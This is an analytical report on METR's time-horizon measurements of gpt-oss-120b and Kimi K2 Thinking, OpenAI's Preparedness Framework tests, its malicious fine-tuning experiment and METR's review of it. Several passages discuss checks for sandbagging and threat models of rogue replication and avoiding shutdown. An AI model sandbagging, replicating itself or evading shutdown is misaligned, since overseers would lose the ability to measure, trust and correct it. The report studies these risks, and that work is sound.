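Time Horizon 1.0 has only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human times for most of them. The curve has two adjustable numbers, h and b, and the many shorter tasks largely determine both. The 15% prediction is therefore mostly extrapolated from shorter tasks, and METR could not check it well against long ones. If gpt-oss-120b always passed two of the 14 long tasks and always failed the other twelve, its success rate on them would be 14%, close to the prediction. Passing one more task would make it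 21%, and passing one fewer would make it 7%. Running each task six times doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how reliably the model does those 14 tasks but adds no information about other eight-hour tasks.

The 15% is also probably too high, because METR produced these figures before its March 2026 correction and the curve is too flat. A steeper curve through the same 45-minute point would predict more success on short tasks and less on long ones. For example, if the correct 80% horizon were 9 minutes, b would be 0.60 and the model's chance of completing an eight-hour task would be about 12%.

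Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises with task length until about 30 minutes supports the same conclusion. METR's formula assumes a steady rise, so fitting it to tasks that mostly take less than an hour is likely to understate how hard the longest ones are. The 45-minute figure is more reliable, since the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that.

### Whether METR judged the autonomy risk

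In August 2025 or later, METR does not seem to have published a judgment that gpt-oss-120b posed no significant autonomy risk, though some accounts credit it with one. It published a time-horizon measurement and, separately, its part in OpenAI's assessment of other risks.

METR distinguishes between measuring capabilities and assessing risk when it describes its work. In its autumn progress report, METR lists gpt-oss-120b under "capability evaluations", together with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. It uses a stronger phrase, "predeployment evaluation and risk assessment", for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI did the risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b, and METR describes its own contribution as input.

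That input was a review of how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. METR (2025) published a statement about the review on 23 October, in which it wrote, "We did not attempt a holistic assessment of the model's overall capabilities". METR also did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review did not cover AI research or rogue replication, so even a favourable review would have given no verdict on autonomy.

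The supposed judgment may combine two real ones. In March 2025, METR used similar wording when it found "no significant evidence" that DeepSeek-R1 was more autonomous than existing models. That summer, METR also concluded that the risk from AI research automation and rogue replication was low for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the same week as gpt-oss-120b.

METR needs much more than a time horizon to judge a model's risk, as its work on GPT-5 shows. It had AI systems review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. It also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. By November METR had a regular procedure, which it describes in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It first checks whether the new model fits the historical trend in time horizons or poses some new risk. It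 then extends the trend to predict what models will soon be able to do, and compares that prediction with what each threat would require. METR has published a time horizon for gpt-oss-120b but has not explained what it implies about the model's risk.

A reader could infer the missing reasoning from GPT-5, whose horizon on Time Horizon 1.0 was 138 minutes, three times that of gpt-oss-120b. If METR thought GPT-5 too weak to automate AI research or to survive on its own, the same should be true of a much weaker model. This inference is sensible for gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI released it, but weaker for versions that other people modify, because METR measured the horizon of the original weights. The checks for sandbagging also don't carry over, since METR ran them on GPT-5's reasoning. But gpt-oss-120b would have to be hiding a great deal of ability to match GPT-5.

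### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI published its own judgment that gpt-oss-120b, in its default form, did not reach the indicative thresholds for "High" capability in any category of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. The categories are biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI Self-Improvement. High is the important threshold in each, and OpenAI defines it as a capability that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

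AI Self-Improvement is close to what METR calls AI research automation. OpenAI used three tests for it and compared the gpt-oss models with its closed models o3 and o4-mini.

The first was SWE-bench Verified, in which the model doesn't see the tests that will check its fix. OpenAI used the 477 problems that ran properly on its systems and reported that all the models did about equally well, with o4-mini one percentage point ahead of o3. In a separate chart of general abilities, however, OpenAI gives o3 69.1%, o4-mini 68.1%, gpt-oss-120b 62.4% and gpt-oss-20b 60.7%. Since o3 is a point ahead there, a one-point difference probably means nothing. The gap of about six points between gpt-oss-120b and the two closed models is harder to dismiss, although the older o3-mini was well behind all four at 49.3%.

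The second test, OpenAI PRs, comes closest to the daily work of an AI company. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a shared body of code. OpenAI took changes its employees had made to its internal code, restored the code to its earlier state and asked the model to make each change again from a written description. The model succeeds if its version passes hidden tests. The gpt-oss models scored only two percentage points below o4-mini.

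A model could score well on OpenAI PRs and still produce code that OpenAI's engineers would send back, because the evaluation doesn't include human review. When METR had an AI agent do a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

In PaperBench, the third test, a model must replicate published AI research from scratch, which means understanding the paper, writing the code and running the experiments. The full benchmark covers 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, with 8,316 separately graded steps in total. OpenAI used the ten papers that needed less than 10 GB of outside data and gave the models one attempt at high reasoning effort without web browsing. It didn't comment on the PaperBench result separately, but concluded that o3 and o4-mini were still the best models on every test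 in the category.

OpenAI concluded from these results that the gpt-oss models "do not demonstrate improved performance" on tasks relevant to self-improvement. This means that gpt-oss-120b added nothing to what OpenAI's closed models could already do, so it supports a verdict of low risk only if those models were themselves below OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on retraining the model, put existing frontier models "solidly below" that threshold.

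METR's measurement is roughly consistent with OpenAI's scores, though it puts gpt-oss-120b further behind o4-mini. On Time Horizon 1.0, o4-mini's horizon is 79 minutes, 1.8 times gpt-oss-120b's. The difference in success rates is smaller. On a 79-minute task, o4-mini has a 50% chance of success by definition, and the fitted curve gives gpt-oss-120b about 40%. That ten-point gap is wider than the two-point gap on OpenAI PRs and the six-point gap on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because METR's suite includes longer tasks.

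OpenAI's tests leave out rogue replication, which is not one of the three categories. None of the three self-improvement tests involves acquiring money or computing power, or avoiding shutdown. METR's time horizon is therefore the closest thing to published evidence on rogue replication by gpt-oss-120b, though it is indirect.

OpenAI also tested only the default model for self-improvement. It retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, but Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of this retraining because the model was "not close to high capability" there and a little more training was unlikely to change that. METR had made the opposite guess about R1. Neither organisation tested its guess, but the two are compatible, since OpenAI had already given gpt-oss-120b the kind of training that R1 lacked, and a second round may add less than the first.

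## gpt-oss-120b: METR's review of OpenAI's fine-tuning tests

OpenAI judged gpt-oss-120b, as released, to be below its "High" danger level. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new material), so before the release OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI ran the experiment itself, and METR and two other outside reviewers commented on the method.

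Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what 2021 tools could provide. In cybersecurity, it must remove a bottleneck on large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Because OpenAI could not enforce most safeguards on copies of gpt-oss-120b that other people run, a High rating would probably have stopped the release.

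### Malicious fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues call the experiment malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI took the role of this attacker, using its best internal methods. It removed the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, then trained two versions, neither of which it has released, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity respectively.

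The imagined attacker mainly lacks expertise, and on computing cost alone is not far from being able to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's internal tests except a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses risks from biotechnology, and on average the model did about as well as o3 on them. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

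OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. It compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K2 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was generally the best of the four, but its only clear lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where a model has to work out what went wrong in an unpublished laboratory procedure. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other three or give them the same tools, so Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated those models' worst-case abilities. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High capability even if each was only slightly ahead of the last.

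Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss-120b's hacking ability. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the version fine-tuned for cybersecurity scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original model was within the margin of error. OpenAI scored these puzzles generously, estimating how often at least one of twelve attempts would succeed, so a model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would score about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. On five simulated networks, which are harder than the puzzles, neither gpt-oss-120b nor o3 completed any attack without help.

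A real attacker might do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what fine-tuning could achieve, because their training sets were small and missed some skills, and more elaborate scaffolds might have raised the scores.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that oversees the framework, reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI later extended this conclusion to its gpt-oss-safeguard models, versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content. It reasoned that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because the new training added no biological or cybersecurity data.

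### What METR reviewed

METR commented on OpenAI's methods but did not run the fine-tuning or the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for comments because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat the experiment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, classes such reviews as confirmation, in which outsiders examine how a developer did its assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. It distinguishes this from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods.

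OpenAI's reason is fair, but it meant METR could judge only what OpenAI showed it. According to METR, OpenAI first sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI had tried the method on. After an hour-long question session with OpenAI, the reviewers sent their recommendations. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, and METR checked the follow-up by reading the published paper. METR does not mention seeing transcripts from the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

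OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each proposal had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and either improve the elicitation of dangerous abilities or add evaluations. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Fourteen business days is long enough to rerun a benchmark or add training data, but probably too short for a laboratory trial of whether novices do better with the model's help. Such a trial would be much closer to the definition of High in biology than any written test.

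### The 17 recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about elicitation, six were about additional tests, one was a way to reduce the danger, and three were requests for information. METR marked six of the 17 as highly urgent.

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. METR focused on it because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's three other biology tests but fallen short on this one. If a new model passed ProtocolQA too, OpenAI would have much less evidence that it was below High.

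| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are sound | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Fine-tune on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added data aimed at the same skill | Implemented |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing per question | Published charts for one evaluation | Implemented |
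| Clarify what low-resource attackers are assumed to have | Described the assumed attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version with only its refusals removed | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

The recommendation on refusals matters because readers could easily misread the original results. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the expert baseline on the same questions.

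METR was rather lenient about two of the items. It had asked about low-resource attackers, but the paper describes one with a seven-figure computing budget, and OpenAI left its estimates of the cost for later. METR had also asked for charts in both biology and cybersecurity, and it credited OpenAI on the strength of one evaluation. (The paper does also chart repeated attempts at the hacking puzzles.)

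METR reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's breakdown by category adds up to 8. The ninth is probably the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists among the recommendations it implemented.

In its model card, OpenAI gives only combined figures for METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The three made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made only five, which is fewer than the six urgent recommendations that were not METR's. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions or grouped them differently.

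OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. These probably came from the other reviewers, since METR considers all six of its own at least partly addressed. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that it measures something the others miss. Another was to use best-of-k in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried it in some and expected it to add little in the rest.

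### The dispute over what counts as "High"

The framework defines High in words, and METR wanted to know what that meant in test scores, including which expert baselines a model would have to beat and why those were chosen. OpenAI reports several baselines for biology, and the choice among them matters a great deal.

| Biology test | Human baseline | Where the models stood |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b above it |
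| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All above |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answer) | All above the lower figure, none above the higher |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median expert); 54% (consensus) | All below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | All below |

The models pass the tacit-knowledge test if the standard is the 80th-percentile expert, but fail it if the standard is the experts' combined answer. OpenAI is also inconsistent about the 54% on ProtocolQA, which the model card calls a consensus baseline and Wallace and colleagues call the score of the 80th-percentile expert. The verdict that fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was below High in biology therefore relies heavily on the two tests of finding faults in laboratory procedures, and on a judgment that failing those matters more than passing the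 rest.

When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. METR accepts that this is consistent with the framework. After the paper came out, METR raised the matter again, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

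OpenAI's reluctance to set a simple pass mark has some merit. All of these tests use written questions, and a model could do well on them without being much help to a novice in a laboratory. A fixed rule would also need revising whenever OpenAI added a test, as it did with TroubleshootingBench.

The two replies could also both be true, if the thresholds are one input and the Safety Advisory Group can overrule them. But then outsiders would need to know whether it had done so. Pre-registration means fixing the standard before seeing the results, and it is useful mainly because others can check that the standard didn't change afterwards. They can't check this if the thresholds are secret.

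METR would prefer OpenAI to publish its thresholds and keep them the same across releases. As a compromise, it suggests that OpenAI could update them regularly if it shows them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. METR criticized OpenAI only for not stating or justifying the thresholds clearly. Judging whether they were the right ones was outside its remit.

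The comparison with o3 avoids some of this difficulty, because one model can be judged weaker than another without a threshold. However, it depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High, and OpenAI has not published criteria for that either. In biology, the High threshold was probably not far above o3. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High, and it decided to treat gpt-5-thinking the same way in the week it released gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, the exact threshold mattered less, since Wallace and colleagues put every model they evaluated well below it.

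METR found the framework hard to apply, and the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also calls its High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has since asked outside evaluators to state what claim they are testing, how much computing they used and how they elicited the model's abilities, but not the scores at which a developer would call a model dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after Astra, a much stronger model, came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is the level above High.

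### OpenAI's control over the text

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its statement in October 2025. METR says it changed none of its conclusions but made one material edit. Its discussion of the criteria for High originally mentioned differences between the early draft of the paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

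The edit therefore concerned the point that METR and OpenAI disagreed about. Readers can infer that something relevant had changed between the versions, but they cannot tell what it was or whether it would have favoured OpenAI.

These terms are normal for OpenAI's outside assessors. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, assessors must get written approval before they publish anything, and their findings can count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. METR takes no payment. In this case OpenAI approved a statement that openly criticises it. This is weak evidence that it does not use the approval requirement to suppress unwelcome conclusions, because the public would not normally hear about a statement that OpenAI had refused to approve.

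### Why the review is not evidence about autonomy

METR's 45-minute time horizon for gpt-oss-120b came from separate work, since the review covered only the biology and cybersecurity experiments.

OpenAI left AI self-improvement out of the fine-tuning, so METR had no experiment to review in that category. To reach High, a model would have to help OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

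Rogue replication was even further outside the review's scope. OpenAI tracks autonomous replication as a "research category", which has no High threshold, because it considers the threat models too immature. OpenAI therefore couldn't ask whether an attacker could push the model up to High in replication, as it did for biology and cybersecurity.

The review is also limited to the kind of attacker that OpenAI's threat model assumes. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes, then publishes the new weights for others to build on. This would fall outside the threat model, and so outside the review, although it could happen without anyone intending harm.

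OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment offers an indirect clue about autonomy. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed at hacking mostly because of weak general agent skills. It wasted time on slow commands, misused tools, and gave up on promising approaches too early. This fits METR's view that general ability limits what a model can do in dangerous areas. The extra training, largely on hacking puzzles, did little to fix these faults. OpenAI did not try training the model on many kinds of long tasks, as someone who wanted a more autonomous agent probably would.

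## Kimi K2 Thinking: a result obtained through an outside host

OpenAI's extra training on hacking did little for gpt-oss-120b's general agent skills. Moonshot AI aimed directly at those skills when it built Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of its earlier Kimi K2 models. It released the model on 6 November 2025. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* claims that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, reasoning as it goes.

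The model is far larger than gpt-oss-120b, with one trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token, according to *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025), a profile by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Like gpt-oss-120b, it consists mostly of experts. Moonshot stores the experts' weights as 4-bit integers (INT4), so each weight can take only 16 values before scaling. Such rounding, called quantization, often makes a finished model worse, especially one that writes long chains of thought. Moonshot therefore simulated the rounding during the last stage of training so that the model adapted to it. It reports that using INT4 roughly doubled the model's speed, and that all its benchmark scores come from the INT4 version.

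Kimi K2 Thinking's weights take up about 594 GB. A trillion weights at half a byte each would need 500 GB, and the rest is probably the parts that Moonshot left at higher precision. Just holding the weights takes eight 80 GB graphics cards, compared with one for gpt-oss-120b. That is an obstacle to rogue replication and also to ordinary users, most of whom pay a company that already has the servers, as METR did.

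### A horizon of about 58 minutes

METR estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking had a 50% time horizon of about 58 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes on Time Horizon 1.0. It ran the model through Novita AI, which sells access to open-weight models on its own servers. METR added the result to its tracker on 19 November, thirteen days after the model's release. The 58-minute estimate replaced gpt-oss-120b's 45 minutes as the longest horizon METR had found for an open-weight model.

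If the uncertainty is proportionally the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon could be from about 29 to 97 minutes. This range is wide, but narrower than the ranges for the strongest closed models of the time. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. That interval was so wide because METR's test suite had few tasks long enough for a precise estimate. METR classed the Kimi result, like the gpt-oss-120b result, as a capability evaluation and not as a risk assessment.

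The ratio of Kimi's two horizons gives a slope of about 0.61, steeper than the 0.52 for gpt-oss-120b. The two fitted curves compare like this:

| Time the task takes a human | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84% | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 69% | 77% |
| 45 minutes | 50% | 56% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 22% | 22% |
| 8 hours | 15% | 13% |

Kimi's advantage over gpt-oss-120b is on tasks of less than an hour and disappears at about four hours. The bottom rows are extrapolations, and rounding in the published figures could easily move the point where the curves cross. Still, Kimi's gain seems to be mostly in reliability on short tasks. This fits louismegatron's task-by-task comparison, in which Kimi almost always failed beyond a certain length.

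### Hundreds of tool calls and a one-hour horizon

Moonshot counts steps when it says the model can make 300 tool calls in a row, while METR measures how long a person would need for the task. A model can therefore make that many calls and still not manage tasks much longer than an hour.

The number of tool calls an agent makes can't be converted into a time horizon, partly because a single call may do very little. Suppose an agent has to find which of 250 web pages mentions an obscure prize, and it opens them one after another, making 250 calls. A person who spent a minute on each page would need about four hours, but METR would count this, like its thousand mathematics problems, as a one-minute task done 250 times. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.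 A model might complete such a task in far fewer calls, since METR finds that agents often write code in one go where people work in many small steps.

Moonshot's figure is also a maximum, whereas a time horizon is tied to a success rate. The company capped its web-search tests at 300 steps but doesn't report how often runs of that length succeed. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, the model answered 60.2% of the questions correctly, about twice the human score of 29.2%. Moonshot's example of long reasoning, a difficult mathematics problem, took only 23 rounds of reasoning and tool calls.

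Kimi can take in up to 256,000 tokens at once, which leaves about 850 tokens per step for instructions, reasoning and results combined over a 300-step run. When a run exceeded this limit, Moonshot's software hid all the earlier tool outputs from the model. This does little harm in a search, where the model doesn't need to remember pages without the answer, but it could ruin an attempt at METR's debugging example.

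Moonshot's claim is still evidence of progress. R1 sometimes skipped a command or invented its output, and an agent that did this would be unlikely to get through hundreds of steps.

### Why METR needs an outside host

METR uses only hosts that retain no data, to keep its private tasks out of training sets. This ruled out DeepSeek's own service for R1. The same concern applies to Moonshot's service, although it is the one most likely to run Kimi as Moonshot intended.

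An outside host can run a model with the wrong settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the company's investigation of odd benchmark scores that users had reported since K2 Thinking's release. Moonshot traced a significant portion of them to wrong decoding settings, which control how the software picks each word from the model's predictions. Its own service now requires a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits the choice to the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. The service also checks that the user's software sends the model's earlier chain of thought back to it. METR had deleted R1's chain of thought at every step to save room, and a scaffold that did this to Kimi would break Moonshot's rule. Even apart from these errors, Moonshot found widespread gaps between outside hosts and its own service.

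Hosts can also lower the numerical precision to save memory and time. Braintrust (2026), comparing hosts of the later Kimi K3, lists precision among each host's choices, along with the software, model version, caching and capacity. Hosts have less to gain from lowering the precision of Kimi K2 Thinking than that of most models, because Moonshot had already shrunk it to 4 bits. Some faults show only in long outputs, though, so Moonshot's current checks include competition mathematics problems that require a lot of text. An agent's run is also long, so a fault that a short test misses could affect it.

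### How software can lose a tool call

To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format, and the host's software has to recognise it and turn it into a command. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how this can fail. An engineer used vLLM, which is open-source software for running language models, to run an earlier Kimi K2 model on 4,000 test requests. The first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's own service had produced more than 1,200 on the same test.

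Much of the loss occurred because vLLM left out the marker that should end Kimi's input and open the model's turn, so the model continued with plain text instead of answering. A second fault turned empty messages in the conversation's history into stray code, which confused the model further. The third was in the software that read the model's tool requests, which discarded any request that lacked a standard prefix before the tool's name, even if the rest was correct.

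After Moonshot corrected the model's files, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 of the 1,325 attempted. In many of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that blocks text that would form an invalid call. Part of Kimi's reliability on Moonshot's service therefore comes from software that people don't get when they download the weights.

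A run on a slow host could also fail because it hit the time limit while the model was still working, or because a single long answer timed out. Artificial Analysis measured about 8 tokens per second on Moonshot's standard service and about 50 on its faster one. Under the ten-hour limit that METR set for R1, a model could generate at most 288,000 tokens at the lower speed and 1.8 million at the higher. Kimi used about twice as many tokens as GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis' tests. A host with a context limit below the full 256,000 tokens would also force the scaffold to discard the agent's history sooner.

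### Novita in Moonshot's test

On 15 November 2025, four days before METR published its result, Moonshot AI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eleven outside hosts, including Novita. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

The first measure is whether the model calls a tool on the same requests. Moonshot combines precision (the share of the host's tool calls that its own service also made) and recall (the share of its own service's calls that the host also made) into one score:

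F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Novita scored 72.22%, just under the 73% that Moonshot considers acceptable, and only one other host fell short. Because the model's output is partly random, even Moonshot's own service doesn't score 100% when it is run again. Its repeat runs averaged 76% and never fell below 75.81%, so Novita's score, nearly four points below that average, probably reflects a real difference in behaviour. Moonshot's table lists 1,778 calls on Novita and 1,958 on its own service, which, given Novita's score, implies that both called a tool on about 1,350 of the same requests. At the 76% average, a repeat run of Moonshot's service would agree with the first on nearly 1,500.

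Novita did better on the second measure, the share of calls with a valid format. It scored 96.46%, fourth among the outside hosts, whose scores ranged from 83% to 100%. If each call had an independent 3.5% chance of being malformed, there would be about a two-in-three chance of at least one malformed call in a run of 30. A malformed call usually wastes only one step, because the agent can try again.

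These results may overstate the problem for METR. Moonshot reached Novita through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts and could have introduced faults. Novita had no invalid calls with an earlier Kimi K2 model tested on the same day, so the problem was probably specific to the newer model, which was nine days old, and Novita may have fixed it quickly. METR may also have avoided the host's tool-calling software, as it did with R1, by having the model write commands as ordinary text. METR didn't record in its log entry which scaffold it used or why it chose Novita over Fireworks, which it had used for R1 and which had no invalid calls in Moonshot's test.

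Host faults would nearly always lower a score, so METR's figures are more likely too low than too high. If, for example, host faults spoiled one in ten of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, Kimi's true success rates would be 89% on 12-minute tasks, where METR's curve gives 80%, and 56% on 58-minute tasks, where it gives 50%. A curve through the corrected points would put the 50% horizon at about 70 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 22 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubles because Kimi seldom fails by itself on short tasks, so host faults would make up a larger share of its failures there.

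### CAISI's evaluation

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published its results on 12 December. It tested the model on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and concluded that Kimi was the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time of its release but lagged behind leading American models. The model had to work as an agent in three of the benchmarks: CVE-Bench, which involves exploiting known flaws in web applications; Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions; and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering.

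| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% | 56.2% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 25.4% |

CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, which fits that description, but Kimi scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench. CAISI also said that Kimi advanced the frontier of open-weight models, but Kimi was more than nine points behind gpt-oss on Cybench. Its overall lead among open-weight models comes from CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

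CAISI's 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified is 15 points below the 71.3% that Moonshot reports. Moonshot used its own scaffold, adapted from SWE-agent, with a rewritten prompt and limits on how much text the tools could return. CAISI's score for gpt-oss is also about 20 points below OpenAI's for gpt-oss-120b, so the gap probably has more to do with this kind of tuning than with anything peculiar to Kimi. An outside evaluator with a general-purpose scaffold may not know how to get the best from a model as its developer does.

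The gap between Kimi and the closed models depends heavily on the kind of test. CAISI found Kimi within about three points of GPT-5 on two tests of scientific and general knowledge, and slightly ahead of it on one of two mathematics tests. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi second, behind GPT-5, on its overall index, but sixth and seventh on two of its coding tests. METR's suite is much more like the coding tests than the knowledge tests, so METR's horizon for Kimi is consistent with CAISI's finding that Kimi trailed on agent work.

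CAISI also found that people were slow to adopt Kimi. In its first month, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss had in their first months. Downloads understate the use of a model this large, because people who use it through hosts like Novita or Fireworks don't download it.

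## How far the open models were behind the closed ones

METR tested the open and closed models on the same 170 tasks (Time Horizon 1.0), so their horizons are directly comparable. The simplest measure of the gap is the number of months between the release of each open model and the release of an earlier closed model with about the same horizon.

### Matching each open model with a closed one

An open model's horizon usually falls between those of two record-setting closed models. The table lists the last one that the open model roughly matched and the next one, which was ahead of it. The horizons come from METR, and most of the release dates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Each lag is the difference between two release dates.

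| Open model | 50% horizon | Last closed model it matched | Lag | First closed model ahead of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (26 Dec 2024) | 18.5 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version (20 Jun 2024), 19 min | 6.2 months | o1-preview (12 Sep 2024), 22 min | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (20 Jan 2025) | 27 min | o1-preview (12 Sep 2024), 22 min | 4.3 months | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) (22 Oct 2024), 30 min | 3.0 months |
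| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (28 May 2025) | 32 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) (22 Oct 2024), 30 min | 7.2 months | o1 (17 Dec 2024), 41 min | 5.3 months |
| gpt-oss-120b (5 Aug 2025) | 45 min | o1 (17 Dec 2024), 41 min | 7.6 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb 2025), 56 min | 5.3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (6 Nov 2025) | 58 min | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb 2025), 56 min | 8.4 months | o3 (16 Apr 2025), 94 min | 6.7 months |

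Four of the five open models came out six to eight months after the closed model they matched. The fifth, R1, came out about four months after, which agrees with METR's original judgment that it was level with the best models of September 2024. OpenAI had released o1-preview that month, and DeepSeek soon followed with its own reasoning model.

The true lag is probably between the values in the two columns, because Anthropic and OpenAI improve their models continuously but release them only every few months. For gpt-oss-120b, it would be between 5.3 and 7.6 months.

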